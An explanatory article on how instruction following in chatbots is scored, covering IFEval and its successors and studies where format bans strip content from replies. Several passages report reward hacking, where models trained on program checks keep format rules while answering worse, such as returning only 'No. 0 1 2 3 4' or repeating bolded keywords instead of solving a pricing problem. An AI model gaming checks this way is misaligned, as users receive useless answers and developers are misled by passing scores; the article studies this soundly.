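# How to measure whether a chatbot has followed a structured prompt

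## What a structured prompt asks for and what can be scored

Instruction following is the ability of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what the user asked. A structured prompt is harder to follow than a plain question because it asks for several things at once, typically some content, a format and a tone, and the user usually also has needs that the prompt doesn't state. Researchers measure how completely a model meets such prompts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a method for scoring the replies. Scoring is the difficult part because a reply can do everything the prompt explicitly asks for and still be useless to the user.

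Since at least 2018, researchers have aimed to train models to act as their users intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at OpenAI pursued this aim by training language models on people's rankings of replies. They hired about 40 contractors to do the ranking. The contractors' rating form already had one mark for overall quality, from 1 to 7, and a separate yes-or-no mark for whether the reply satisfied a constraint in the instruction.

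### A week of dinners

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a week of dinners in a table of exactly seven rows, in at most 120 words, with a cooking time in each row, no nuts and a friendly tone. The parent also mentions having a four-year-old. A requirement is any single thing the user asks of the reply, so this prompt contains six stated requirements, counting the seven-row table as one. The row count and the word limit are format rules, which are requirements on the form of the reply that a short program can check. The cooking times are only partly a format rule, because a program can look for a number followed by "min" in every row but can't tell whether five minutes is long enough to cook a chicken thigh.

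The parent also has a seventh requirement but never states it, which is that the dishes should vary and be fit for a small child. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls leaving essential requirements out of a prompt underspecification, and measures how often models meet those requirements anyway. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips, writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that stated only some of them, and checked the replies against the rest. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement with an accuracy above 98%. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances, as "fit for a small child" does. The models in that comparison were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all long since overtaken, so these percentages have probably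 changed. The ordering seems likelier to last, since a habit like opening with a summary suits almost every user and handling for a corner case doesn't. Stating every requirement isn't a full remedy either, because performance on the stated requirements dropped by as much as 19% as the researchers put more of them into a prompt.

An instruction's literal reading is what its words say, and its intended reading is what the user wants. Developers ask their models to respect both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, has a section on "the letter and spirit of instructions" that covers implicit goals as well as wording. Anthropic's corresponding document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says requests should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally" and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks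 for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its substance rewritten.

### Three replies and four scores

Suppose the parent could get three different replies. The first opens with a cheerful greeting and lists seven kinds of toast, one per evening, each with a cooking time. It meets all six stated requirements. The second is a good plan with seven different and mostly mild dinners, but it runs to 131 words. In the third, the model starts with a clarifying question, which is a question it asks the user before answering. It asks whether there is anything the child refuses to eat. The parent replies "fish", and the model then writes a varied plan without fish that meets every requirement, including the unstated one.

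| Reply | Per-item score | All-or-nothing score | Usefulness (1–5) | Extra user turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of toast | 6 of 6 | pass | 1 | at least 1 |
| Good plan, 131 words | 5 of 6 | fail | 4 | 0 |
| One question, then a full plan | 6 of 6 | pass | 5 | 1 |

The per-item score is the share of requirements that a reply meets. The all-or-nothing score is the share of prompts on which the reply meets every requirement, so a single prompt either passes or fails. The usefulness column shows the marks a sensible parent might give. An extra user turn is a message the user must send after the first prompt to get a usable reply. The toast reply requires at least one, because the parent has to write again and ask for actual dinners.

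The toast reply ties for first place on both scores that count requirements, but it comes last on usefulness. The 131-word plan comes last on both counts, even though it is the only reply the parent can use straight away. These rankings also depend on how the grader sets up the scoring. A rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt, can include the unstated requirement as a seventh item. The toast and the long plan then tie at 6 of 7, and both fail. If the grader looks only at the first message, the third reply gets 3 of 6, because that message is just a question, which is short, friendly and free of nuts but includes no dinners.

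Instead of asking, the chatbot could have written a plan without fish and noted that fish is easy to add back, which would have saved the parent a turn. Where the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to offer "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. Whether a question is worth the extra turn depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how serious the error would be, so some tests explicitly account for the burden of clarifying questions.

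Over a whole benchmark the two counting scores are averages. Write $N$ for the number of prompts, $C_i$ for the number of requirements in prompt $i$, and $c_{ij}$ for a mark that is 1 if the reply meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{per-item} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{C_i}\sum_{j=1}^{C_i} c_{ij}, \qquad \text{all-or-nothing} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{C_i} c_{ij}.$$

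The product equals 1 only when every mark in it is 1. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for prompts with several constraints, uses these formulas and calls them soft and hard success rate. Other papers use other names and sometimes slightly different formulas. A common variant pools all the requirements in the benchmark instead of averaging prompt by prompt, which can change the score when some prompts have more requirements than others. For example, a model that meets the only requirement of one prompt and three of the nine in another has a soft success rate of 67%, but scores 40% by pooling.

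The two scores drift apart quickly as requirements pile up. A model that meets each of six requirements nine times in ten, with independent misses, gets all six right only 53% of the time. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured the effect on 15 models with prompts of one to twelve requirements, all of them checkable by program. At eight requirements the models met about 41% of the single ones and all eight on just 5.7% of prompts. Within a given model the failures were close to independent, which is what makes the joint score behave like a product. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than a tenth of a percent, well below 5.7%. The likely reason is that the average mixes very unequal models, whose overall per-item scores ran from 15.5% to 79.8%, and the strong ones supply most of the complete successes.)

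Both scores count a near miss as a failure. In Vasileva's test, a 48-word reply fails a target of 50 words, although a separate partial-credit score gives it about 0.96. The parent's 131-word plan gets a zero for length, just as a 900-word plan would. How much this matters depends on how the reply will be used. *MDP-GRPO* associates the hard success rate with strict, template-like settings, where one violation can make the whole output unusable. The 131-word plan would fail in a meal-planning app with a 120-word field, but a parent reading it on a phone probably won't count the words.

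Replies like the toast do occur. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave models ordinary requests with and without an added format rule. For one request, with a rule that demanded exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes a program's check of the rule. Three language models graded how well the reply answered the request and gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10, against 9.33 for the same model's answer without the rule. Among the frontier models compared, those that followed the rules more often tended to answer the request less well, even though all of them answered well when there was no rule.

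Yoon and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the added rules and $y$ the reply, then

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor on the right concerns whether the reply keeps the rules. The second concerns whether it is a plausible answer to the request, which a program that checks format rules does not measure. This omission does more harm when the check is used as a training signal. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations with the program's result as the only reward for their replies. On average, the rule-keeping score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model improves on the measure while getting worse at the task. A modified reward, which added a bonus for replies that remained plausible answers to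 the bare request, raised rule-keeping less, to 34.64, but left quality at 4.59.

### Three qualities in the same reply

The dinner plan involves three different qualities. Completeness is how much of the requested content the reply supplies. Format compliance is whether the reply keeps the format rules. User-friendliness is how easy and satisfying the reply, and the exchange around it, are for the user. The toast plan has perfect format compliance and poor user-friendliness. Its completeness is debatable because it fills all seven rows with perhaps only one idea for dinner.

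All three have to be judged from the same words, so a single edit tends to change all of them. The second reply is eleven words over the limit. Suppose it ends with the line "Keep the chilli sauce on the side for the little one", which is eleven words long. Deleting it brings the plan to exactly 120 words, which restores format compliance and changes the all-or-nothing score from fail to pass. Completeness drops, because that line was the only advice about the child. User-friendliness improves in one way, because the plan is quicker to read, and worsens in another, because Thursday's noodles are now too hot for a four-year-old. The model could cut the greeting instead, but then the reply would sound less friendly. A researcher who has only one overall rating from before the cut and one from after it can't tell which of these changes the rater was responding to.

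The obvious approach is to rate each quality separately. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, early 2024) had evaluators rate replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. It illustrates the need for separate ratings with two answers to a question about smelly gym shoes. One suggests, in two sentences, washing the shoes or using a deodorising spray. The other has seven bullet points, including one about leaving the shoes in the freezer overnight. The longer answer is more complete and the shorter one more concise, but a single vote for the "better" answer would hide that difference.

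Zhang and colleagues used two groups of paid human raters and two language models as evaluators. These four disagreed most about conciseness and understandability, the two of the five qualities closest to user-friendliness. So the score for the quality that matters most to the parent also depends most on who gives it.

### Programs, human raters and judges

A program gives the same result every time and takes almost no computing power. For the dinner plan, it can count rows and words without error. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the benchmark IFEval entirely from such checks, arguing that an instruction such as "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard to grade against. But a program can fail when a requirement depends on meaning. One that searches for the letters "nut" rejects butternut squash and passes satay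 noodles, whose sauce is made of peanuts. A longer list of banned words would fix that case, but it wouldn't help check the friendly tone or the toast.

Human raters see at once that toast does not meet a request for a week of dinners. But they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who supplied their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired as a check, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that raters did not write the prompts, so raters can only infer what was wanted. More careful rating would not solve this. A rater without children might accept the chilli noodles, and no rater could know about the fish.

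A judge is a language model that grades replies. It can assess tone and variety, as a person can, and cheaply enough to grade many thousands of replies. Its rating of a single reply is less reliable than its average over many. When Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of individual replies with those of their two human groups, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.56. When ratings were averaged over whole sets of prompts, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. GPT-4 was an early judge, but newer ones still differ. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three recent models grade identical replies and found that changing the judge moved a graded model's score by 5 to 9 points out of 100 but hardly changed the ranking.

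Judges do better with narrow questions. Yang and colleagues asked their judge whether a reply met one specific requirement, and in a sample its verdicts matched human ones 95.6% of the time. That figure may overstate the judge's reliability, because when most replies pass, two graders will often agree by chance. Still, "does any dish contain nuts?" is much easier to grade than "how good is this plan?", and it is the kind of question a rubric contains. For the parent's prompt, it makes sense to check the rows and words with a program and ask a judge about the nuts, the tone and the variety of the dishes, one question at a time.

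## IFEval: checking format rules with a program

The IFEval benchmark made program-checked format rules a standard test. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, released it in November 2023 with 541 prompts. Each prompt combines an ordinary request, such as writing a poem or a cover letter, with one to three format rules from 25 types. People really use many of these rules, such as a word limit or a set number of bullet points. Others seem to be included mainly because a program can check them, such as the rule in one prompt that the letter q must appear fewer than five times.

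Adding rules to requests at random would have produced contradictions, such as asking for five paragraphs in under 20 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a language model to remove illogical combinations and to vary the wording, then checked every prompt by hand. Some odd prompts remained, including one that asks for the difference between "the Apple and Albania" in an email with at least six blanks to fill in.

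### A riddle and its checker

One IFEval prompt asks for the answer to a riddle. The whole reply must be under 20 words and contain a title in double angle brackets. The program reads these two rules as entries in a list, each with a type and any settings that type needs. The word limit has two settings, the number 20 and the relation "less than", while the title rule has none.

Suppose a model replies in three lines. The first is "Sure, here is the answer to your riddle:", the second is the title `<<Catch and Throw>>`, and the third is "You can catch a cold, and you can throw a party." The program checks each rule separately. For the word limit, it splits the reply into words and counts 22 (eight in the greeting, three in the title, eleven in the answer), so the reply fails that rule. For the title, it searches for text between double angle brackets and finds it, so the reply passes. The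 program doesn't check whether the riddle is answered correctly, because it has no record of the answer. Changing "cold" to "piano" would give the same result.

This is strict checking, and here it fails a reply because of a greeting that most users would skip over. Bold type can cause the same trouble. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then spoil the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose check, in which the program may edit the reply before testing it. It has three edits available:

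- removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type
- deleting the first line, which is often a greeting
- deleting the last line, which is often something like "Hope it helps."

Each edit can be on or off, which gives eight versions of the reply, including the original. If $y$ is the reply, $T_1,\dots,T_8$ produce the eight versions, and $s(r,y)$ is 1 when $y$ passes the strict check for rule $r$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

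$$\text{loose}(r,y)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8} s\big(r,\,T_t(y)\big).$$

A reply passes a rule under the loose score if at least one version of it passes. Without its first line, the riddle reply has 14 words and keeps to the limit. It would also pass without its last line, at 11 words, although that version no longer contains the answer. Zhou and colleagues warn about false passes on length rules, and they treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Different rules can also pass on different versions of the same reply. A title on the first line can satisfy the title rule in the full reply, while the word limit is met in a version without that line.

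### Four scores from five verdicts

IFEval combines the verdicts in two ways. The prompt-level score is the same as the all-or-nothing score. The instruction-level score is the share of all rules in the benchmark that pass. Each has a strict and a loose form, which makes four scores.

They can be far apart, as two more IFEval prompts show. One asks for a poem about missing classes, with four marked sections and an exact closing phrase. The other asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Suppose the model writes only three sections of the poem and puts the closing phrase in bold, then writes a blog post of 412 words.

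| Prompt | Rule | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddle | Under 20 words | fail | pass |
| Riddle | Title in double angle brackets | pass | pass |
| Poem | Four marked sections | fail | fail |
| Poem | Exact closing phrase | fail | pass |
| Blog post | At least 400 words | pass | pass |

Under strict checking, only the blog post passes all its rules, so the prompt-level score is one in three, or 33%. Two of the five rules pass, so the instruction-level score is 40%. Under loose checking, the riddle passes too, which raises the prompt-level score to 67%, and the instruction-level score rises to 80%.

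The gaps between scores are smaller for real models. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under strict checking, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose checking. Loose checking passed only about a tenth of the prompts that GPT-4 had failed under strict checking, so greetings and bold type explain few of its failures. The prompt-level and instruction-level scores are also fairly close, because no prompt has more than three rules.

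Published IFEval figures use different measures. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict prompt-level score, as do the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) and Liquid AI, a company that builds small models, report the average of all four scores. Averaging would have raised GPT-4's 2023 score from 76.9% to 81.3%, a bigger difference than the gap between many rival models today.

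### Nearly full marks

IFEval can no longer rank strong models. In Dong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts and the runner-up 95.6%, so GPT-5 failed about 22 prompts and led by about two. Some of the original prompts were also flawed or ambiguous, and Dong and colleagues had to correct them before testing.

A score like this could mean that models have become good at following format rules in general, or only at following these 25 types, which researchers call overfitting. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models have overfitted. Developers commonly train models on synthetic prompts aimed at this skill, and Nemotron-4's developers reported taking the rules for their prompts from IFEval's list.

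To test models on unfamiliar rules, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new types of rule attached to 300 requests from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One rule requires every nth word to be in French, another requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and a third requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%, when even small models with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were scoring above 80% on IFEval.

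That gap doesn't prove overfitting by itself. Pyatkin and colleagues chose difficult rules on purpose, and a harder test lowers everyone's score. It is more telling to check whether models that differ on the old rules also differ on the new ones. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* gives both scores for several small models of the current generation, all answering without a reasoning step:

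| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 87.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.2 | 33.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.0 | 34.1 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 82.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 73.6 | 28.9 |
| InternVL 3.5 2B | 32.4 | 24.4 |

Liquid AI's own model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, beats InternVL 3.5 2B by 50 points on IFEval but by only 1.4 points, or about four prompts, on IFBench. Its skill at IFEval's rules has hardly carried over to IFBench's. A model can meet some IFBench rules by accident, such as a minimum number of pronouns, so a score near 25 may be close to what a model gets without following the instructions. The Gemma models do better on both tests, which suggests that they have improved at something more general. A small model can also score higher on IFBench, since Liquid AI reports 47.3 in a separate evaluation of a text model with 1.2 billion parameters.

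Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiments also suggest that the skill is partly general and partly tied to the rules a model has practised. They wrote 29 further types of rule for training, none of them in either test, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on these together with IFEval's types, using the result of the program's check as the reward. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, so practice on some rules helps with others. But changing how many of IFEval's own types were used in training affected IFBench scores less than IFEval scores. In one run, the sentence limits were between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test, and the model did worse than when the two ranges matched.

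### Ten versions of one prompt

Models can also fail to follow a rule they usually follow when its wording changes. In a small first experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts and varied the word limit in steps of ten, from 50 to 800. With the model Qwen3-8B, just changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail. This is strange, because any reply within the lower limit also meets the higher one.

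IFEval++ extends IFEval by giving each of its 541 prompts nine variants. For a prompt asking for a blog post about sleep, three variants reword the prompt. Three add a request that the program doesn't score, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the rule's setting, for instance to "around 450 words". Where a rule has no setting, as with a reply in JSON, these three keep the rule and change the task. A language model wrote the variants, and a separate check screened them for mistakes. In a trial on 900 prompts with deliberate errors, the check caught 898.

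The reliability measure is called reliable@10, and it is an all-or-nothing score over the whole family of prompts. If $p_j$ is 1 when the reply to version $j$ passes and 0 when it fails, then for each family

$$\text{reliable@}10=\prod_{j=1}^{10}p_j,$$

and the benchmark score is the average over the 541 families. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this measure, a relative drop of 18.3%, and that was the smallest drop among the 46 models. The largest was 61.8%, for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, which went from 58.0% to 22.2%.

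These drops are less severe than they sound. A model that passed each version 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time if its failures were independent. GPT-5 passed all ten on 78.4% of prompts, so its failures must cluster on particular prompts. It passed both the original and a single rephrasing on 93.3% of prompts, so someone whose request differs slightly from the benchmark's wording will rarely notice a difference. Reliable@10 is the better guide for a company that sends the same request in thousands of variants, because the company will notice the drop.

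The score also depends on how the prompt is changed. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings on 90.4% of prompts, but only 86.5% when the variants added a request. The program doesn't score the added request, so the whole drop comes from rules that were already in the original prompt. Model rankings change too, with Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10.

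### Rules that go against habit

Almost every IFEval rule allows a reply that a model might have written anyway. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, that require a model to break habits it picked up in training, such as tidy layout, commented code and correct spelling. One question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, with no numbered list, bullet points or separate paragraphs. Another asks for three sentences, the first with one typing error, the second with two and the third with three. Judges, not programs, grade the replies. After the researchers picked the best judge for each of the eight types of question, the verdicts matched human ones 98% of the time.

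OpenAI's o3 came first on the English questions with 75.7%. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which answers without a reasoning step, ranked 5th on IFEval but only 15th here. It scored 40.3%, while its reasoning counterpart scored 54.2%. Reasoning probably helps the model identify the unusual rule before it falls back on its usual way of answering.

The overall score mixes two different abilities, though. Some questions test strict obedience, such as a quiz in which the model must get exactly five of ten easy questions right. Others test whether the model will point out that a question is faulty. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model is asked how many they make in 20 days. The options run from 1,516 to 1,519, but the answer is 1,520, and a good reply says so instead of choosing a letter. Claude 4 Opus scored 90% on the questions that require deliberate errors and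 30% on the faulty questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 33% and 66%. Averaging the two types would make these models look more alike than they are.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at single rules more closely in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. The team, from the bank Capital One, objects that many IFEval rules have little to do with real applications. Their benchmark has 21 rules that a company might set for marketing emails, product reviews, help pages and internal memos. A prompt contains 10.5 of them on average, compared with 1.54 in IFEval. Programs check the rules on format, vocabulary and sentence length, and a judge checks the rest.

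The seven models performed similarly on most of the 21 rules, and all of them avoided contradictions at least 99% of the time. The exception was a rule to organise the text "into lists using only dashes". Llama 3.3 70B followed it in 99% of its replies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 42% and DeepSeek-R1 8B in 7%. Yet the DeepSeek model followed another layout rule, to write two or three paragraphs, 95% of the time. Someone choosing a model by its average score could easily miss a weakness this specific.

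The figure of 0.07 also depends on how the program defines a list. A reply passes if at least half of its lines start with a dash. A memo with four ordinary lines passes if it has four dashed items and fails if it has three. A list with round bullet points would get zero. So the score shows that DeepSeek-R1 8B rarely passed this test, but not whether the model left out the list or used another mark.

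### When nonsense passes

One IFEval prompt asks for a riddle about a mother on a beach, without any commas. A reply that repeated the word "sand" fifty times would pass, because the program checks only for commas. Another prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, place and year given in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so "no idea" would pass. Critics can fairly ask whether a test that accepts such replies measures instruction following at all.

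The usual defence of IFEval is that its program gives exact, repeatable results, which no panel of raters can guarantee. Judges are also less stable, as Xu and colleagues found when they swapped one for another. Dong and colleagues, whose benchmark also ignores content, add that a chatbot can't follow the whole prompt without keeping the rules.

This defence justifies taking failures seriously. If a reply has 25 words and the limit was 20, the model broke the rule, however good the answer was. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The verdict is also exact only for the program's definition of the rule, as the bold postscript and the dashed lists show. Zhou and colleagues say that very few instructions are completely verifiable.

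The objection matters more in practice when training rewards models for nonsense that keeps the rules. In 2023 it mostly didn't, and a reply from GPT-4 that kept the rules was usually also an answer to the request. This changes once developers use the checker as a training signal. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model they trained in this way. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan per pot, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model instead repeated the required keywords in bold type, with no mathematics.

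That is an extreme case, but the average reply got worse too. The training raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward for replies that a separate model rated as good answers. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 31.6 but lowered the IFEval score to 86.1, leaving about half of the original IFEval gain. Yoon and colleagues' similar results, described earlier, suggest that this is a general problem with rewards for passing rule checks. Because developers can now train on the same kind of check that IFEval uses, today's near-perfect scores are also harder to interpret than GPT-4's 77% was.

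The checker is safer to use after training. Dong and colleagues had models write several replies to each prompt and counted a success if at least one passed. With three attempts per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable open model in their comparison. A meal-planning app could likewise generate several plans and show the first one that fits the parent's 120-word limit. The program's exactness helps here, provided that the model was already set up to write good plans.

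*Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses IFEval's scores but gives zero to any reply that is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, regardless of how many rules it keeps. This would catch the flower-shop reply and the fifty repetitions of "sand", but not the seven kinds of toast, which are coherent and in plain English, or a fluent reply that obeys a rule by leaving out half of what the user wanted to know.

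## The comma ban: replies that obey a rule and lose content

Banning a single word can be enough to produce such a reply. When researchers asked Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, how vaccines protect against disease, it wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. When they added "Do not use the word 'the' in your response", it wrote one paragraph of 55 words. The paragraph obeys the rule and is broadly accurate, but it omits the steps and most of the detail.

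Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, collected thousands of pairs like this one. They gave seven models 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, first without restrictions and then under each of eight bans. Six of the bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", and a group of linking words such as "however". The other two combined the comma ban with either the colon ban or the list ban. No ban limited a reply's length or what it could cover. All seven models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them to follow instructions and give helpful replies.

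A judge then read the restricted and unrestricted replies together and marked each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, or how thoroughly it covered the topic. This is close to completeness, but replies also earn marks for examples and detail that nobody requested. The bans lowered the average mark by between 14% (Mistral-7B) and 48% (Qwen-2.5-7B), though those two figures come from different judges. With GPT-4o as the judge throughout, the range is 17% to 48%. The mark fell by 35% for Llama 3.3 70B and by 26% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so a bigger model did not necessarily lose less. For Mistral, banning "the", which doesn't affect layout, lowered the mark as much as banning commas.

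A checker like IFEval's would pass most of these replies. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report compliance for two of the models, which obeyed the bans 94% and 96% of the time on average. The main exception was the colon ban, which Llama 3.1 8B obeyed in only 66% of replies because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". The judge still preferred the unrestricted reply in all 40 of Llama's colon comparisons, so some replies apparently broke the rule and also lost content.

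### Shorter or emptier

The 55-word reply could still have contained everything useful in the 402-word one. To test whether the bans removed content, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o list up to 20 separate factual claims in an unrestricted reply, then check whether the restricted reply conveyed each one in any wording. They did this for eight of the requests, with three models and all eight bans, which gave 192 pairs of replies. On average, the restricted replies kept 49.8% of the claims and 49.0% of the length. The replies lost claims and words at about the same rate, whereas trimming only padding should have left most of the claims intact.

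The average hides large differences between bans and models:

| Model | Ban | Length kept | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | commas | 52% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "the" | 49% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | lists | 93% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | commas | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | "the" | 52% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | lists | 106% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | commas | 11% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | "the" | 15% | 29% |
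| Qwen-2.5-7B | lists | 69% | 56% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues consider the list ban their clearest evidence. Across the three models, replies under that ban kept an average of 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims, so their shorter length can't explain the loss.

Some of the loss in those rows may be ordinary variation between replies. The count starts from the claims in the unrestricted reply and ignores anything new in the restricted one, and someone who explains vaccines twice will choose partly different facts the second time. The study doesn't report what share of claims survives when the same model answers the same question again without a ban, which would be a fair baseline. Mistral's replies under the list ban suggest that this share would be well below 100%. They were slightly longer than the unrestricted replies, and one of the two GPT judges rated them slightly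 more comprehensive, yet they omitted 41% of the claims. Llama kept about the same share of claims whether it wrote at half length or nearly full length. If a model would repeat only about 60% of its claims without a ban, the comma ban caused little loss for Llama by this measure, but still a large one for Qwen.

The human ratings are firmer evidence of a loss. Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering compared 960 pairs of replies without knowing which reply was restricted or what the restrictions were. They rated four information criteria (coverage, comprehensiveness, correctness and helpfulness) and two surface criteria (conciseness and readability). Comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the judges' figures. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as surface quality, but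 their averages leave out correctness, which fell less than the other three information criteria. Including it lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 2.0, which still suggests that the replies lost content.

However, the two groups of criteria overlap. Under the rating instructions, a short reply with little in it is "empty, not concise", so missing content also lowered the conciseness mark. This overlap would make the gap between information and surface quality look smaller than it is.

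### Writing first and removing the commas afterwards

To test whether models can write at length without commas, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let three models answer freely and then asked them to rewrite those answers under the ban. Llama's replies were 49% as long as its unrestricted answers when the ban came with the question, and 96% as long when it rewrote them. The figure rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. The researchers conclude that the collapse is a planning failure, in which the ban pushes the model into a short-answer mode before it has planned the content.

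This test covered only ten requests and two bans, and it measured words rather than claims. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt lacked. Some of the recovery may come from that instruction, which a user could add to the first prompt. The rewritten text can also be awkward. Qwen's vaccine answer recovered to 323 words and kept its seven steps, but it mostly leaves the banned word out, as in "prompting immune system to identify".

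Other evidence suggests that the opening words matter. Llama normally begins its explanation of gradient descent, a method for training models, with a title in bold, but under a ban it begins with a plain sentence and stays plain throughout. When the only rule was to skip openers such as "Certainly!", Qwen's replies shrank from 448 words to 113 and their comprehensiveness fell by 40%. Companies often give chatbots rules of this kind. An instruction to keep a professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen.

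Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also looked for the plan inside the models. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict a reply's length from the model's internal state just before it started writing. The probe explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length and worked best on the models that collapsed most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a third of the prompts had no ban and the rest banned commas or "the". A probe that detected only whether there was a ban would therefore predict length well, and it would do best on the models whose replies the bans shortened most.

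The comparison with base models, the versions before instruction tuning, is more informative. Under the same bans, comprehensiveness rose by 7% for the base version of Qwen and fell by 8% for Llama's and 11% for Mistral's. The judge preferred the unrestricted reply between 45% and 59% of the time, which is close to half. So the large, consistent drop seems to appear with instruction tuning. But the base models' scores also had less room to fall, because their unrestricted replies scored about 6 out of 10, while those of the tuned models scored 8 or 9. The tuned Llama under a ban averaged 6.6, slightly above the base Llama without one, although these scores come from separate comparisons.

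If bans do harm by triggering short answers, they should do little harm where answers are already short. Llama's answers to maths questions, which are brief and formulaic, didn't get worse under the bans. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), two small open models played the party game Taboo in Italian, describing a word in at most 30 words without using certain related words. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, the share of valid descriptions from Gemma 3 4B rose from 34% to 91%, and other models guessed the target about as often as before. They rarely guessed it in either case, though, so the measure could easily miss a small loss.

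### One reply at a time, or two together

For anyone who evaluates chatbots, the most useful result is that pairwise grading showed a larger loss of quality than grading replies one at a time. When GPT-4o-mini graded Llama's replies individually, the bans appeared to lower quality by 3.5%. When it compared restricted and unrestricted replies side by side, the drop was 23.4%. For the list ban, individual grading showed no drop and pairwise grading showed a drop of 12.9%.

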